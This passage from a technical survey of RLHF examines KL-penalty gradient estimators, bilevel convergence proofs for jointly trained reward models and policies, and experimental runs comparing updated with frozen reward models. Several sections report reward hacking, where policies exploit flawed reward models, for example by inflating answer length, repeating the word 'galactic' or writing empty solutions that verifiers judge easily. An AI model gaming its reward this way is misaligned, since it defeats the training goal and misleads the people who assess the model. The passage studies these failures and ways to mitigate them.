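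A second, weaker penalty towards the original reference, with coefficient β₀, solves the problem. In this example, the anchor and the policy then both converge to the best policy under that penalty alone, because the moving penalty vanishes when the two are equal. The anchor affects only the speed of training.

### When the code computes a different penalty

So far the policy has followed the exact gradient of the stated penalty. Many implementations don't. The code estimates the divergence from samples, usually with one of three formulas. With u = π_ref(y)/π_θ(y), they are

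K1 = −log u, K2 = ½(log u)², K3 = u − 1 − log u.

K1 and K3 both average to the true divergence when y comes from the current policy, and K3 is usually less noisy. But Tang and Munos (2025) show in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* that a correct estimate of the divergence needn't have a correct gradient. The divergence depends on θ both through the formula and through the distribution of the samples. When the code puts the estimate in the loss, automatic differentiation captures only the dependence through the formula. The score-function estimator, which applies when the code subtracts the estimate from the reward, captures only the dependence through the samples.

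For a response treated as a single draw, the consequences are easy to work out:

| Estimator and place | Penalty whose gradient the policy follows | Three-response example at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | KL(π ‖ π_ref), as stated | worst response at 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| K2 in the loss | KL(π ‖ π_ref), as stated | worst response at 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| K1 in the loss | none | logits grow without limit |
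| K3 in the loss | KL(π_ref ‖ π), reversed | worst response at 1.6% |
| K3 in the reward | KL(π ‖ π_ref) − KL(π_ref ‖ π) | logits grow without limit |

K1 in the loss has an average gradient of zero, so it adds noise but no penalty. K3 in the reward is worse, because its second term rewards the policy for making the reference model's responses less likely. That reward has no upper limit, and raising β makes it stronger.

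K3 in the loss, the version that GRPO made popular, has a single optimum for a single draw. Tang and Munos give it as βπ_ref(y)/(c − r(y)), where the constant c makes the probabilities add up to 1. At β = 0.1, the top response has a probability of 95%, compared with 99.995% under the stated penalty. The reversed penalty keeps every response at a probability of at least π_ref(y) · β/(R + β), a far higher floor than the factor e^(−R/β) provides. The mistaken gradient therefore gives the policy a better-conditioned target than the intended one, but it is also prone to large, noisy updates. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that K3 gives unbounded weight to tokens that are much less likely under the current policy than under the reference, and that this can destabilise training.

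A loss that sums separate token penalties adds another error, because it omits how an early token affects later tokens and their penalties. According to Tang and Munos, differentiating K3 in a token-level loss therefore doesn't give even part of the gradient of any known divergence between whole responses. There may be no single objective that the policy climbs, in which case a resting point is no longer guaranteed.

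Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested four of these combinations by training Qwen and Llama models with seven and eight billion parameters on mathematics. K1 in the reward was stable. K1 in the loss made several runs unstable, and K3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every β they tried, as the table would suggest. K3 in the loss was stable but gave worse models than K1 in the reward. At β = 0.05, the average relative improvement from using K1 in the reward instead was 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions for Qwen, and 16% and 4% for Llama.

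There are several ways to repair K3's gradient. DeepSeek-AI multiplies K3 by the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability at sampling time. Even when this ratio equals 1, its derivative supplies the missing part of the token-level gradient, but not the token's effect on later tokens. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) reports K3's value but uses K2's gradient, which is correct only while the samples come from the current policy. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) derives a less noisy, unbiased gradient estimator. The simplest option is to put K1 in the reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends putting the penalty there because nearly every GRPO implementation still has K3 in the loss.

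Engineers can check which penalty their code applies by training a tabular policy over three responses with known rewards and comparing the result with π*. At β = 0.1, the difference between 1.6% and 2 × 10⁻⁹ is large enough to see easily.

A KL penalty thus mainly repairs the policy's half of the attractor condition. That half holds if the policy is tabular, rewards are bounded, the reference eventually stops moving and the gradient is correct, though convergence slows sharply as β falls. For a neural network, it holds only in a weaker form, because training may stop at a poor stationary point. It fails if the reference is reset endlessly, or if an estimator removes or reverses the pull towards the reference.

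## Existing proofs for jointly learned rewards and policies

Several recent proofs treat training the reward model and the policy as one optimisation problem with two levels, rather than having each follow its own gradient as before. The inner level trains the policy against a given reward model, and the outer level chooses the reward model by evaluating what the trained policy writes. Most of these proofs give convergence rates, which the two-timescale theorem lacks. But their algorithms differ from the usual training loop, and their assumptions rule out most language models.

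### One problem with two levels

Let f(φ, θ) be the Bradley–Terry loss of r_φ on pairs of responses from π_θ, and let μ(φ) be the policy parameters that maximise J(θ, φ). The bilevel problem is to minimise

R(φ) = f(φ, μ(φ)).

This is the same R that a performatively optimal reward model minimises. In terms of μ, its gradient is

∇R = ∇_φ f + (dμ/dφ)ᵀ ∇_θ f.

Ordinary reward fitting omits the second term, which we call the response term. The policy is the fast learner here, as in the reversed order discussed earlier.

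Supporters of this formulation argue that ordinary methods ignore the dependence between rewards and data, and that the resulting distribution shift leads to worse policies (summarised in Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment*).

However, minimising R can itself give a worse policy, even when the reward model could represent people's preferences exactly. Suppose a prompt has two responses whose true rewards differ by 1, with a uniform reference and β = 1. Ordinary fitting recovers this gap, and the policy generates the better response 73% of the time. Minimising R gives a gap of 0.80, which lowers this to 69%. At β = 0.1, minimising R gives a gap of about 0.15, and the policy generates the better response 81% of the time, compared with 99.995% under ordinary fitting.

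This happens because a confident policy usually generates the same response twice, and the label on two identical responses is a coin flip. R is therefore lower when the policy stays varied. Discarding identical pairs fixes this example, but with more responses R is still lower for policies whose comparisons are easy to predict. The bilevel formulation makes more sense with a different upper objective, such as people's ratings of the trained policy, because the response term then carries information about what people want.

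### Two policies in place of a matrix

To compute the response term, we need dμ/dφ. The implicit function theorem gives

dμ/dφ = −(∇²_θθ J)⁻¹ ∇²_θφ J,

if the inverse exists. PARL (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2024), which formulated online RLHF as a bilevel problem, works with this expression. For a policy with a billion parameters, the matrix to invert has 10^18 entries. According to Gaur and colleagues, PARL's proof also needs a strongly convex lower-level problem, which reinforcement learning doesn't generally provide. It bounds the number of iterations but not the number of samples.

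Later methods avoid the matrix by training two policies. One maximises J as usual. The other maximises J − w·f for a small number w, which nudges it towards responses whose comparisons the reward model predicts well. The gradient is then approximately

∇R ≈ ∇_φ f + (1/w) (E_usual[∇_φ r_φ] − E_nudged[∇_φ r_φ]),

where the averages run over the responses that each policy writes. The error of this approximation is proportional to w, and the formula contains only first derivatives. The drawback is that dividing by w magnifies sampling noise and any remaining error in either policy.

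Gaur and colleagues (2025) use a nested loop that trains both policies almost to convergence before each update of the reward model. The average squared length of ∇R falls to ε after about ε⁻³ samples, apart from an error that more samples don't reduce, which depends on how well a neural network can approximate the policies' values. The theorem covers continuous states and actions, but it assumes a PL condition with the same constant for every policy and every reward model.

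### A single loop with five timescales

Zeng and colleagues, in *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning*, update everything in a single loop. Their policies are softmax tables with an entropy bonus of weight β. They prove two results:

- **Fixed β.** The squared gradient of the regularised R reaches ε after about ε⁻³ samples.
- **β decaying to zero.** The squared gradient of the unregularised R reaches ε after about ε⁻¹⁰ samples.

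Both results are about the best iterate so far, and the theorems don't say which iterate that is.

The five timescales are those of the value estimates, the policies, the reward model, w and β. In the decaying version, the reward model's step size shrinks like k^(−0.9) after k iterations. The step sizes for the policies and the value estimates both shrink like k^(−0.5), so they differ only by a constant factor. β shrinks like k^(−0.05), so it halves after a million iterations and falls to a tenth of its initial value only after 10^20.

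At ε = 0.1, ε⁻³ is 1,000 and ε⁻¹⁰ is ten billion, excluding constants and logarithmic factors that could be very large. Each iteration uses a fresh sample for the upper objective, which in RLHF would be a labelled comparison, so ten billion iterations would require 50,000 times as many labels as Asghari and colleagues used.

Even so, ε = 0.1 is a loose target that a reward model can meet before any training. If the model learns a single score gap from one pair of responses, and people prefer the better one 73% of the time, its gap starts at 0 and its squared gradient at (0.73 − 0.5)², or about 0.05. Getting the gap to within 0.05 of the truth requires ε of about 0.0001, which makes ε⁻³ 10^12 and ε⁻¹⁰ 10^40.

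**The invertibility assumption.** Zeng and colleagues assume that the matrix of second derivatives of J with respect to the logits is invertible for every policy. A softmax table violates this as stated, because adding the same number to all the logits for a prompt changes no probability, so J is flat in that direction. Fixing one logit per prompt removes this redundancy, but the assumption can still fail. With two responses, rewards of 1 and 0, and β = 1, the second derivative of J is zero at log-odds of about 2.24. The fixed-β theorem might need invertibility only near the best policy, where it holds in this example. But the curvature at the best policy is βp(1 − p), where p is the probability of the better response, so it vanishes as β goes to zero.

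The decaying version has a more basic problem with preference labels. Without regularisation, the best policy for almost any reward model produces only the top-scoring response to each prompt. Every comparison is then between two identical responses, and the loss is log 2 whatever the scores are. Nearly every reward model is then a stationary point of the unregularised R, so the ε⁻¹⁰ guarantee of reaching one is almost meaningless for RLHF.

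Zeng and colleagues also ran a small language-model experiment, training four-layer transformers as the reward model and the policy to produce happy tweets. A rule-based sentiment analyser labelled the more positive of each pair of texts as preferred. Their method produced more positive tweets than standard RLHF with a frozen reward model. It also beat a version that updated both models in turn without the response term, which is close to the ordinary joint loop. That comparison is some evidence for including the response term. The experiment doesn't test the theorems, because the models were neural networks rather than tables, the regularisation was zero, and the researchers measured sentiment instead of R.

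### SAIL: one set of parameters for both models

SAIL (Ding, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) does without a separate reward model. By the closed form in the previous section, every policy is the best response to the reward β log(π_θ/π_ref), up to a constant for each prompt. The same parameters can therefore define both the reward and the policy, and training maximises

S(θ) = E[log σ(β log(π_θ(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − β log(π_θ(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)))].

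Here y_w is the response that labellers prefer and y_l is the other one. This is the DPO objective, except that both responses come from the current policy and the gradient accounts for how they change. SAIL has only one learner, so there is no tracking error and no ratio of step sizes to choose. But it still minimises a version of R, so in the two-response example at β = 0.1 it also settles at 81%.

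Wu and colleagues analyse SAIL for log-linear policies,

π_θ(y|x) ∝ exp(θ · ψ(x, y)),

where ψ is a fixed vector of features with length at most 1. A projection keeps θ within a distance B of its starting point. They also assume a lower bound on the Fisher matrix,

F(θ) = E[∇log π_θ(y|x) ∇log π_θ(y|x)ᵀ].

For a unit vector u, the quantity uᵀFu is the average squared rate at which log-probabilities change as θ moves in direction u. Under the assumption, this average exceeds some positive constant in every direction, so moving the parameters in any direction changes the policy.

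Under these assumptions, S is strongly concave if βB is below 0.174. Within that region, the reward gap between two responses is at most 2βB, which is less than 0.35, so the model can't predict any preference stronger than 59%. If people prefer one response 73% of the time, the correct reward lies outside the region.

#### The second KL penalty

Wu and colleagues subtract γ · KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ) from S to enlarge the region. They call this a reverse KL penalty, although RLHF papers commonly use that name for the usual KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref). For a log-linear policy, the second derivative of the new penalty is the Fisher matrix, so the penalty adds curvature in every direction.

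The theorem's condition on γ contains a free constant, which makes it look as though even a tiny γ would do. The proof in the appendix restricts that constant, and the condition becomes

γ > 4e^(2βB) − 4 log(2 + e^(2βB) + e^(−2βB)).

The required γ is 4.4 at βB = 0.5, 20.5 at βB = 1 and 202 at βB = 2. Wu and colleagues used γ values from 0.001 to 0.1 in the experiments closest to the theory. At γ = 0.1, the formula raises the limit on βB only from 0.174 to 0.184.

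A γ of 20.5 would leave the policy almost no room to improve. S starts at −log 2 and can't exceed zero, so training can raise it by at most 0.69. If the starting policy is also the reference, the best penalised policy can have a KL divergence from it of at most 0.69/20.5, or 0.034. Pinsker's inequality bounds differences in probability by the square root of half the divergence, so the probability of any set of responses can change by at most 13 percentage points, averaged over prompts.

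If the condition holds, projected gradient ascent comes within ε of the best penalised value after about ε⁻¹ log(1/ε) samples. This ε is a shortfall in the objective, so the rate isn't directly comparable with the earlier ones. The bound as printed shrinks only if the largest curvature is less than about 1.62 times the smallest. A separate bound in the same appendix, on the distance to the optimum, doesn't have this restriction.

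The appendix contains a weaker result that doesn't assume log-linear policies or the Fisher bound. Gradient updates on the original SAIL objective reach an approximately stationary point after about ε⁻² samples if the objective is smooth and the gradient estimates are unbiased with bounded variance. A network with smooth activations can meet these requirements while its parameters stay inside a ball, although the smoothness constant may be so large that the safe step size is tiny. Of the results here, this one comes closest to covering full fine-tuning.

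### A counterexample to the uniform PL condition

Gaur's 2025 theorem depends on the uniform PL condition, and a follow-up by two of the same researchers and a colleague shows how easily that condition fails. Gaur, Saxena and Aggarwal (2026), in *Improved Sample Complexity Analysis For First Order Bilevel Reinforcement Learning*, take two responses with rewards 1 and 0 and a policy that writes the better one with probability

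p(θ) = ½ + ¼ sin θ.

This policy is smooth, and each response always has a probability of at least 25%. At θ = −π/2 the gradient is zero but p is only 25%, compared with 75% at θ = π/2, so no constant can satisfy the PL inequality at that first point. In practice, noise would push a training run away from it because it is a minimum of the expected reward.

Another of their examples is a real trap:

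p(θ) = ½ + (cos θ + ½ cos 2θ)/6.

At θ = π, p has a local maximum of 5/12, or about 42%. It can reach 75% at θ = 0, but only after first dropping to 37.5%. Adding a KL penalty towards a uniform reference doesn't remove this local maximum, whatever the value of β. Raising p slightly above 42% would increase the reward and reduce the penalty, but every small change in θ lowers p. The lower bound on the shortfall, 1/12 + 0.014β, grows with β.

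These formulas are artificial, but common networks have a related flaw. In a tanh network with at least two hidden layers, setting all the hidden weights to zero makes the policy's gradient zero whatever the rewards are, much as in the earlier example with log-odds uv. The uniform PL condition then fails on any set of parameters that contains both this point and a better policy. The 2025 theorem still holds under its assumption, but smoothness, positive probabilities and a KL penalty don't guarantee that assumption.

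### A proof that stays near the reference

Gaur, Saxena and Aggarwal replace the uniform condition with one that engineers can check at the start of training. Their policy multiplies the reference probabilities by e^F and renormalises. F is the output of two specified multilayer networks, whose trainable weights all depend on a small, fixed number of coordinates, however wide the networks are. F starts at zero, so the policy initially equals the reference.

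The argument then goes as follows:

1. The Fisher matrix at the starting point has no eigenvalue near zero. Engineers can test this on sampled prompts.
2. The network's derivatives are bounded, so the same is true throughout a small ball around the start.
3. A strong enough KL penalty adds more curvature than the rewards can remove. The policy objective then has a single best response inside the ball, for every reward model.
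4. With high probability, the policy never leaves the ball. The algorithm checks this at each step and returns the initial reward model if the check fails.

The fourth step matters because a local PL condition helps only while the run stays in the region where the condition holds. The proof tracks the combined error of the policies and the value estimates, and shows that this error shrinks on average by a fixed proportion at each step, apart from small terms due to noise and the moving target.

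The squared gradient of R reaches ε after about ε⁻² samples, compared with ε⁻³ before. The method needs fewer samples because it evaluates the usual and the nudged policy on the same trajectories, suitably reweighted. Much of the noise then cancels when one estimate is subtracted from the other, so dividing by w no longer magnifies it. At ε = 0.0001, this reduces the number of samples from 10^12 to 10^8, again ignoring constants.

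The reward model, the policies and the value estimates have constant step sizes, so the ratios between them stay fixed. Joint training can therefore have a convergence guarantee without b(n)/a(n) going to zero, if those ratios are small enough for the problem.

The guarantee comes with serious restrictions:

- **A strong penalty.** The proof takes a β of at least 1, and more if the Fisher matrix's smallest eigenvalue is small. In the researchers' own worked example, with rewards between −1 and 1, the best policy's log-odds can't exceed 1/β. At β = 1 it chooses the better of two actions at most 73% of the time.
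- **Exact value estimates.** A fixed list of features must be able to represent the value of every policy in the ball. For a simple policy that varies continuously with its state, the researchers show that no finite list can do this when the transitions have a simple mixture form.
- **Bounded rewards.** The scores and their first two derivatives must stay bounded for all φ, as they do if a tanh function limits the score.

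The reward model's parameters φ may still grow without bound. If one response is always preferred, a tanh score flattens as φ grows, and the gradient goes to zero. This meets this theorem's convergence criterion even though φ never converges.

### How the proofs compare

| Proof | Policy | Main requirements | What training reaches | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PARL | general network | strongly convex lower level, second derivatives | stationary point of R | no bound |
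| Gaur and colleagues, 2025 | general network | uniform PL condition | stationary point of R, up to value-estimation error | ε⁻³ |
| Zeng and colleagues, fixed β | softmax table | invertible second derivatives, PL condition | stationary point of regularised R | ε⁻³ |
| Zeng and colleagues, β to zero | softmax table | the same, for all β | stationary point of unregularised R | ε⁻¹⁰ |
| Wu and colleagues | log-linear, inside a ball | Fisher bound throughout the ball, large γ | best penalised policy in the ball | ε⁻¹ log(1/ε), with ε a shortfall |
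| Gaur, Saxena and Aggarwal | specified networks near the reference | Fisher bound at the start, strong KL penalty, exact value features | stationary point of R for the local best response | ε⁻² |

Full fine-tuning violates the Fisher bound because large networks have redundant parameters. In self-attention, for example, doubling the query matrix and halving the key matrix leaves the output unchanged. Low-rank adapters (LoRA), which train two thin matrices and add their product to a frozen weight matrix, are redundant in the same way. If moving θ in some direction u changes no probability, then u · ∇log π_θ(y|x) is zero for every response, so uᵀFu = 0. The Fisher matrix F is therefore singular at every θ, regardless of the number of prompts.

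Redundancy rules out strong concavity but not necessarily the PL condition, which allows flat directions as long as every point along them is equally good. A proof for large networks could use the PL condition, but it would have to exclude the bad stationary points in the counterexamples.

Both Fisher-based proofs are also limited because they confine the policy to a ball around the reference, and the calculations above suggest that the policy can hardly change inside it. The tiny β that Wolf and colleagues used lets the policy move much further.

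Most results in the table guarantee only a stationary point of R. Such a point can be a local maximum, like w = 0 in the example where people dislike medium-length answers. A bilevel method that starts exactly there stays there unless noise moves it. Even the global minimum of R may not give the policy that people would prefer, as the 81% example shows.

For full fine-tuning, the guarantees that depend on the Fisher bound do not apply, and the stationarity result for SAIL holds only in a weaker form. None of these proofs covers the ordinary training loop, because it leaves out the response term.

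### What engineers could satisfy

The log-linear assumption holds exactly for a policy that chooses from a short list. Suppose a frozen language model writes sixteen candidate answers, and a trained part scores each one with a sum of frozen features weighted by θ, then picks one by softmax over the sixteen scores. The Fisher matrix is the average covariance of the features among the candidates, so engineers can compute its eigenvalues before training and remove any combination of features that doesn't affect the choice. They can then log how far θ moves from its starting point to check that the policy stays in the region where the proof applies.

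Training only the last layer of a language model fits the proofs' assumptions less closely. Each next-token distribution is log-linear in the last layer's weights, but the distribution over whole responses isn't, because the normalising constant at each position depends on the text so far and doesn't cancel when we compare two responses. The Fisher matrix is also singular, because adding the same vector to every token's output weights changes no probability. This singularity is harmless, since gradient steps never move the weights in that direction and a proof can exclude it.

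Last-layer training also seems to limit how much the model can learn. Wu and colleagues used GPT-4 to compare their models' answers with the preferred answers in UltraFeedback, a preference dataset. When only the last layer was trained, Llama-3 8B won 5% of comparisons using plain SAIL and 13% using the extra penalty with γ = 0.1. With LoRA, it won 23% using plain SAIL and 34% using the penalty. The penalty helped in both settings, even though γ was far below what the theorem requires for any substantial change in the policy.

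For a policy that chooses from a short list, the conditions of the two-timescale theorem may be easier to meet than those of any of the bilevel proofs. The ordinary updates need no response term, and a linear reward layer with weight decay has a unique best fit for every policy, which satisfies the reward model's half of the attractor condition. The policy's half still depends on how much the best-fitting scores shift as the policy changes, which engineers can measure with the earlier test for misspecification.

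## What training runs with an updated reward model show

None of these proofs covers the ordinary joint loop with a large network, so the remaining evidence comes from training runs. Reward models are usually updated because they misjudge the responses the policy has learned to write. *It Takes Two*, for example, found a 35% mismatch between reward-model scores and human preferences on a policy's responses. Most published runs therefore test whether updating the reward model gives a better policy than freezing it. This does not test convergence, since the two models can improve for a whole run without settling, or settle on a bad policy.

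### Updating compared with freezing

*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters and a Llama model with one billion on 10,000 mathematics problems. The reward model reads a problem, a reference answer and the policy's solution, and estimates the probability that the solution is correct. One version keeps the reward model frozen, and the other updates it at every training step with a Bradley–Terry loss, which trains it to score a correct solution above an incorrect one. A rule-based program picks the correct solution from the policy's own attempts, and a language model creates the incorrect one by rewriting that solution to reach a wrong answer.

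| Accuracy (%) | Before training | Frozen reward model | Updated reward model | Rule-based program alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, GSM8K | 74.10 | 30.78 | 77.02 | 76.44 |
| Qwen, MATH500 | 54.63 | 29.70 | 58.05 | 57.55 |
| Llama, GSM8K | 50.39 | 36.32 | 57.14 | 56.56 |
| Llama, MATH500 | 29.58 | 20.70 | 34.88 | 34.20 |

With the frozen reward model, the Qwen model's accuracy on MATH500 collapsed near step 120, while its average reward jumped to nearly 1. With updates, the reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy rose steadily. (The paper's printed average for the frozen Qwen run, 38.91, doesn't match its five benchmark scores, which average 29.2.)

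The updated reward model did only slightly better than the rule-based program alone. When the program accepts a solution, it is right 96% of the time, although it misses 37% of the correct ones. The reward model depended on this program for its labels, and no comparable program exists for most human preferences.

Hong and colleagues also tested the reward model on a fixed benchmark throughout training. Its accuracy stayed near 89.7%, so the updates evidently did no general damage. But the benchmark's solutions didn't come from the current policy, so this result is only weak evidence about the tracking error. The algorithm as printed also resets the KL reference at every iteration, which leaves the policy without a fixed target.

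Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, found a similar failure outside mathematics. They trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate answers by GPT-5.1. Their reward model, like the discriminator in a GAN, learns to tell GPT-5.1's answers from the policy's. It is a logistic regression on eight features of a response, such as its length and helpfulness. They first trained the policy directly on GPT-5.1's answers, after which a language-model judge preferred it to the original Qwen model 79.0% of the time, ignoring ties. Further training against a frozen reward model lowered this win rate to 58.1%, while training against a regularly refitted one raised it to 85.8%.

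The difference between the frozen and refitted discriminators came mostly from answer length. The initial fit gave longer answers higher scores, so the average answer grew from 574 tokens to 1,480 under the frozen discriminator, but stayed near 648 with refitting. When Wiliński and colleagues removed length from the features, the frozen and refitted versions reached 83.7% and 84.6%. Removing length fixed the problem almost as well as refitting did.

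They also report a rough measure of convergence, the AUC, which is the probability that a random GPT-5.1 answer outscores a random answer from the policy. If the policy matched the features of GPT-5.1's answers perfectly, the AUC would be 0.5. It ended at 0.076 with the frozen discriminator and at about 0.54 with refitting. The second value looks close to equilibrium, but it could also mean that the discriminator has fallen behind the policy. In the runs that began from the imitation-trained model, a separate measure of the distance between the features of the policy's answers and those of GPT-5.1's answers increased. The AUC ended at 0.68 when training began from the original Qwen model and stayed near 0.8 in a similar run with a Gemma model, so those pairs were still some way from equilibrium.

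*Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) reports the same advantage for a language model trained together with a verifier, a model that judges whether solutions are correct. Freezing the verifier worsened results on all five benchmarks, and the frozen verifier's error rate rose during training.

### A loop that collapsed without a nudge

The run by Asghari and colleagues, which updates the reward model after every 64 simulated choices, is closer to the theorem's setting. They found that earlier online methods improved for some number of batches and then collapsed. Lowering the learning rate only delayed the collapse, and neither a lower rate nor returning to an earlier checkpoint gave as good a policy as their own method.

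Asghari and colleagues changed the policy's update to prevent the collapse. For a pair of responses y and y′, let p be the reward model's probability that y is preferred to y′. The usual update multiplies ∇log π(y) by p − ½ and ∇log π(y′) by ½ − p. They added a small positive number ε, which they call an "affirmative nudge", to both factors. The policy then trained without collapsing and without a lower learning rate.

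This works because the responses don't come from the policy's exact distribution. If they did, adding a constant to every reward would change nothing on average. The sampler picks each token from the five most likely, so on average the added constant raises the logits of those five and lowers all the others. Selecting the best and worst of sixteen responses changes the average further.

One plausible explanation for the collapse is that the usual update can make both responses in a pair less likely. Probability then moves to tokens that the sampler never draws, so no label corrects the error. The nudge would counteract this drift. If this explanation is right, the stable run follows a different mean field from the collapsed run, and the points where it settles need not be stationary points of the intended objective.

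In the best version, the reward model includes an ensemble of 100 small networks, and the simulator compares the two responses on which the networks' predictions vary most. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, or about 313 batches, this version matched a policy trained offline on 200,000. The basic online version and periodic retraining also beat the offline method. But all three use labels on more recent responses, so these results don't isolate the effect of updating the reward model. The same simulator supplied the labels and evaluated the policies, so a policy that exploited the simulator's errors would have scored well.

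Asghari and colleagues project that the saving in labels will reach a factor of 1,000 at a million choices. They fit the win rate after n choices with

w(n) = 1 − ½(n/a)^(−b),

where a and b are fitted constants. This formula approaches a win rate of 100% for any positive b, so the limit is built into the curve and isn't evidence of where training would end.

### When updates damage the reward model

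Updating the reward model can also produce a worse policy than freezing it. In *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) train a reward model to estimate, from a partial solution, whether the finished solution will be correct. The labels are reliable because a program checks the final answers. Even so, the reward model's accuracy quickly fell towards chance when they updated it while training a one-billion-parameter Llama model, and the policy ended up worse than with a frozen reward model.

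They attribute this to unbalanced labels, since a policy that solves a problem on most attempts produces few incorrect examples. In two-timescale terms, the imbalance may matter because the reward model's target moves as the policy improves, even if the signs of a good solution stay the same. If the policy solves a problem with probability μ, the best prediction for a solution has log-odds equal to the evidence in the text plus log(μ/(1 − μ)). This last term is 0 at μ = 50% and 2.2 at μ = 90%.

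Gao and colleagues tried two corrections. One builds this second term into the loss, so the reward model doesn't have to learn it. The other gives correct and incorrect solutions equal total weight. Each correction stabilised training on its own, and using both worked best. Together, they raised a small Qwen model's average accuracy from 15.4% to 16.7%. A Bradley–Terry reward model avoids this problem because it uses only the differences between scores.

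*CoVerRL* (2026) reports a collapse during training without answer labels. The verifier came to reject every solution, and final-answer accuracy fell from about 45% to almost zero. Training the verifier on equal numbers of correct and incorrect examples prevented the collapse, although the system trained this way also used a different reinforcement-learning algorithm.

In *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), the verifier instead accepted almost everything. One set of parameters both wrote and judged the responses, and the score on IFEval, a test of instruction-following, dropped by about 19 points in 400 steps. When the reward depends on θ, the gradient gains a second term:

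∇_θ E[r_θ(y)] = E[r_θ(y) ∇log π_θ(y)] + E[∇_θ r_θ(y)].

The first term makes high-scoring responses more likely, and the second raises the scores of responses the policy already produces. With separate parameters, the policy's update contains only the first term. Sharing parameters also leaves a single learner, so there are no longer two learning speeds to separate.

*V1* (2026) warns of another failure in a model that trains as both solver and verifier. If the verifier trains on pairs of incorrect solutions, the solver may start to write empty solutions, which are easy to judge. The bilevel objective R creates the same incentive.

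### Reward models that learn without new labels

Several of the successful updates so far used a checker, a simulator or examples from a stronger model, although *CoVerRL* needed no answer labels. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also uses no new labels. Its method scores a group of the policy's responses with the reward model, classifies those above an estimated average as good and the rest as bad, and trains the reward model on that classification. It leaves out responses too close to the average, using a threshold that loosens during training.

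This violates the attractor condition. When one response is on each side of the average, the loss falls as the two scores move apart, whichever response is better, so the gap grows without limit. The same happens when labellers always prefer the same response. If the reward model starts with the wrong ranking, training on that pair alone strengthens that ranking.

Nevertheless, the reward model's average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 76.0% to 77.3%. Win rates for policies trained with the improved reward model also rose, from 51.68% to 54.24% on AlpacaEval 2 and from 30.2% to 33.9% on Arena-Hard. Perhaps the network learned features from clear cases that helped it judge unclear ones. The accompanying theory shows that, under local conditions, a policy step also tends to increase the reward model's loss, and so exposes its errors, but it doesn't show that the policy and reward model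 converge.

*Co-rewarding* (2025) comes closer to testing the effect of update speed. A teacher model supplies the answers that count as correct and updates slowly while the policy updates fast, which reverses the usual order. The accuracy of the teacher's answers rose steadily, whereas it stayed around 25% with a teacher that never changed. When the policy's own majority vote supplied the answers, so that the reward changed as fast as the policy, accuracy rose briefly and then fell to zero. These results fit the theory, although the voting method may differ from the teacher in more than speed.

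### Repairs followed by new exploits

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) keep the reward model frozen and update a list of penalties instead. Every five steps, a language model reads 32 of the policy's responses, looks for recurring flaws that the reward model seems to score highly, and adds at most one penalty to the list. A second model checks every response and subtracts 0.5 from the reward for each penalty that applies.

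A 35-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained for 200 steps on clinical counselling and, in separate runs, on creative writing. Without penalties, the reward kept rising while the policy's scores on outside benchmarks fell. By the end, almost every story contained the word "galactic".

| Benchmark score | Peak | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counselling, with penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 |
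| Creative writing, reward model alone | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Creative writing, with penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 |

The penalties raised the peak score and slowed the decline, but both policies still ended below their best scores. The list of penalties also tended to grow, so the reward was still changing. The list acts as a third learner, and each penalty added to it abruptly changes the policy's mean field. A penalty leaves the list when no sampled response triggers it. If the reward model still favours the behaviour, the policy could return to it, and the system could in principle cycle between adding and dropping the same penalty.

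Baldo and colleagues also tried to repair the reward model. They added about 15,000 training pairs to the original 30,000, contrasting responses with and without the penalised habits. A new policy trained against the repaired model also improved and then declined, mostly through different exploits. The reward model's test accuracy was 78.48% before the repair and 78.61% after it, so neither set of exploits could be predicted from test accuracy.

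Several rounds of retraining seem to help more. In the best version of Wolf and colleagues' four-round experiments, the gap between the small reward model's scores and those of the large model that stood in for people narrowed over the rounds. Policies with a KL divergence above about 200 got negative scores from the large model in the first round, but their scores stayed positive by the fourth.

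The gains shrank after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. We would expect gains to shrink near an equilibrium, but they could also have shrunk because the small reward model had reached the limit of what it can represent. A reward model with 160 million parameters led to better policies than one with 70 million, which gives some support to the second explanation.

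### What a finite run can establish

Updating the reward model can therefore produce a better policy than freezing it, even where no theorem guarantees convergence. Updating seems to work best when it adds reliable information about the policy's current responses, but the collapse that Gao and colleagues reported shows that reliable labels are not enough.

No finite run can show convergence in the theorem's sense. In the experiment by Hong and colleagues, a run stopped at step 100 would not have shown the frozen reward model's collapse. A system that jumps between two branches, like the earlier cubic example, can also look settled for a long time before each jump. A falling learning rate makes any run look flatter near its end, because small steps can't move the parameters far.

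Runs can still provide evidence against convergence and show how far particular conditions fail. The following tests are most informative while the learning rates are constant.

1. **Measure the tracking error.** Freeze the policy at a checkpoint, keep fitting a copy of the reward model to fresh labels, and divide the change in score gaps by β, as described earlier. Part of this change is label noise, so fit a second copy to a separate set of fresh labels and see how far the two copies differ. Only a change clearly larger than that difference indicates lag. If each copy uses 5,000 labels, one test costs 5% of a budget of 200,000. Repeating it early, midway and late in the run shows whether the error is shrinking.

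2. **Compare reward models from different starts.** Train copies of the reward model on the same labels, some from its current parameters and others from its original ones, and compare their score gaps on the current policy's responses. As a control, train copies from the same start with the labels in a different order. If different starts cause much more disagreement than different orders, the final reward model probably depends on its history.

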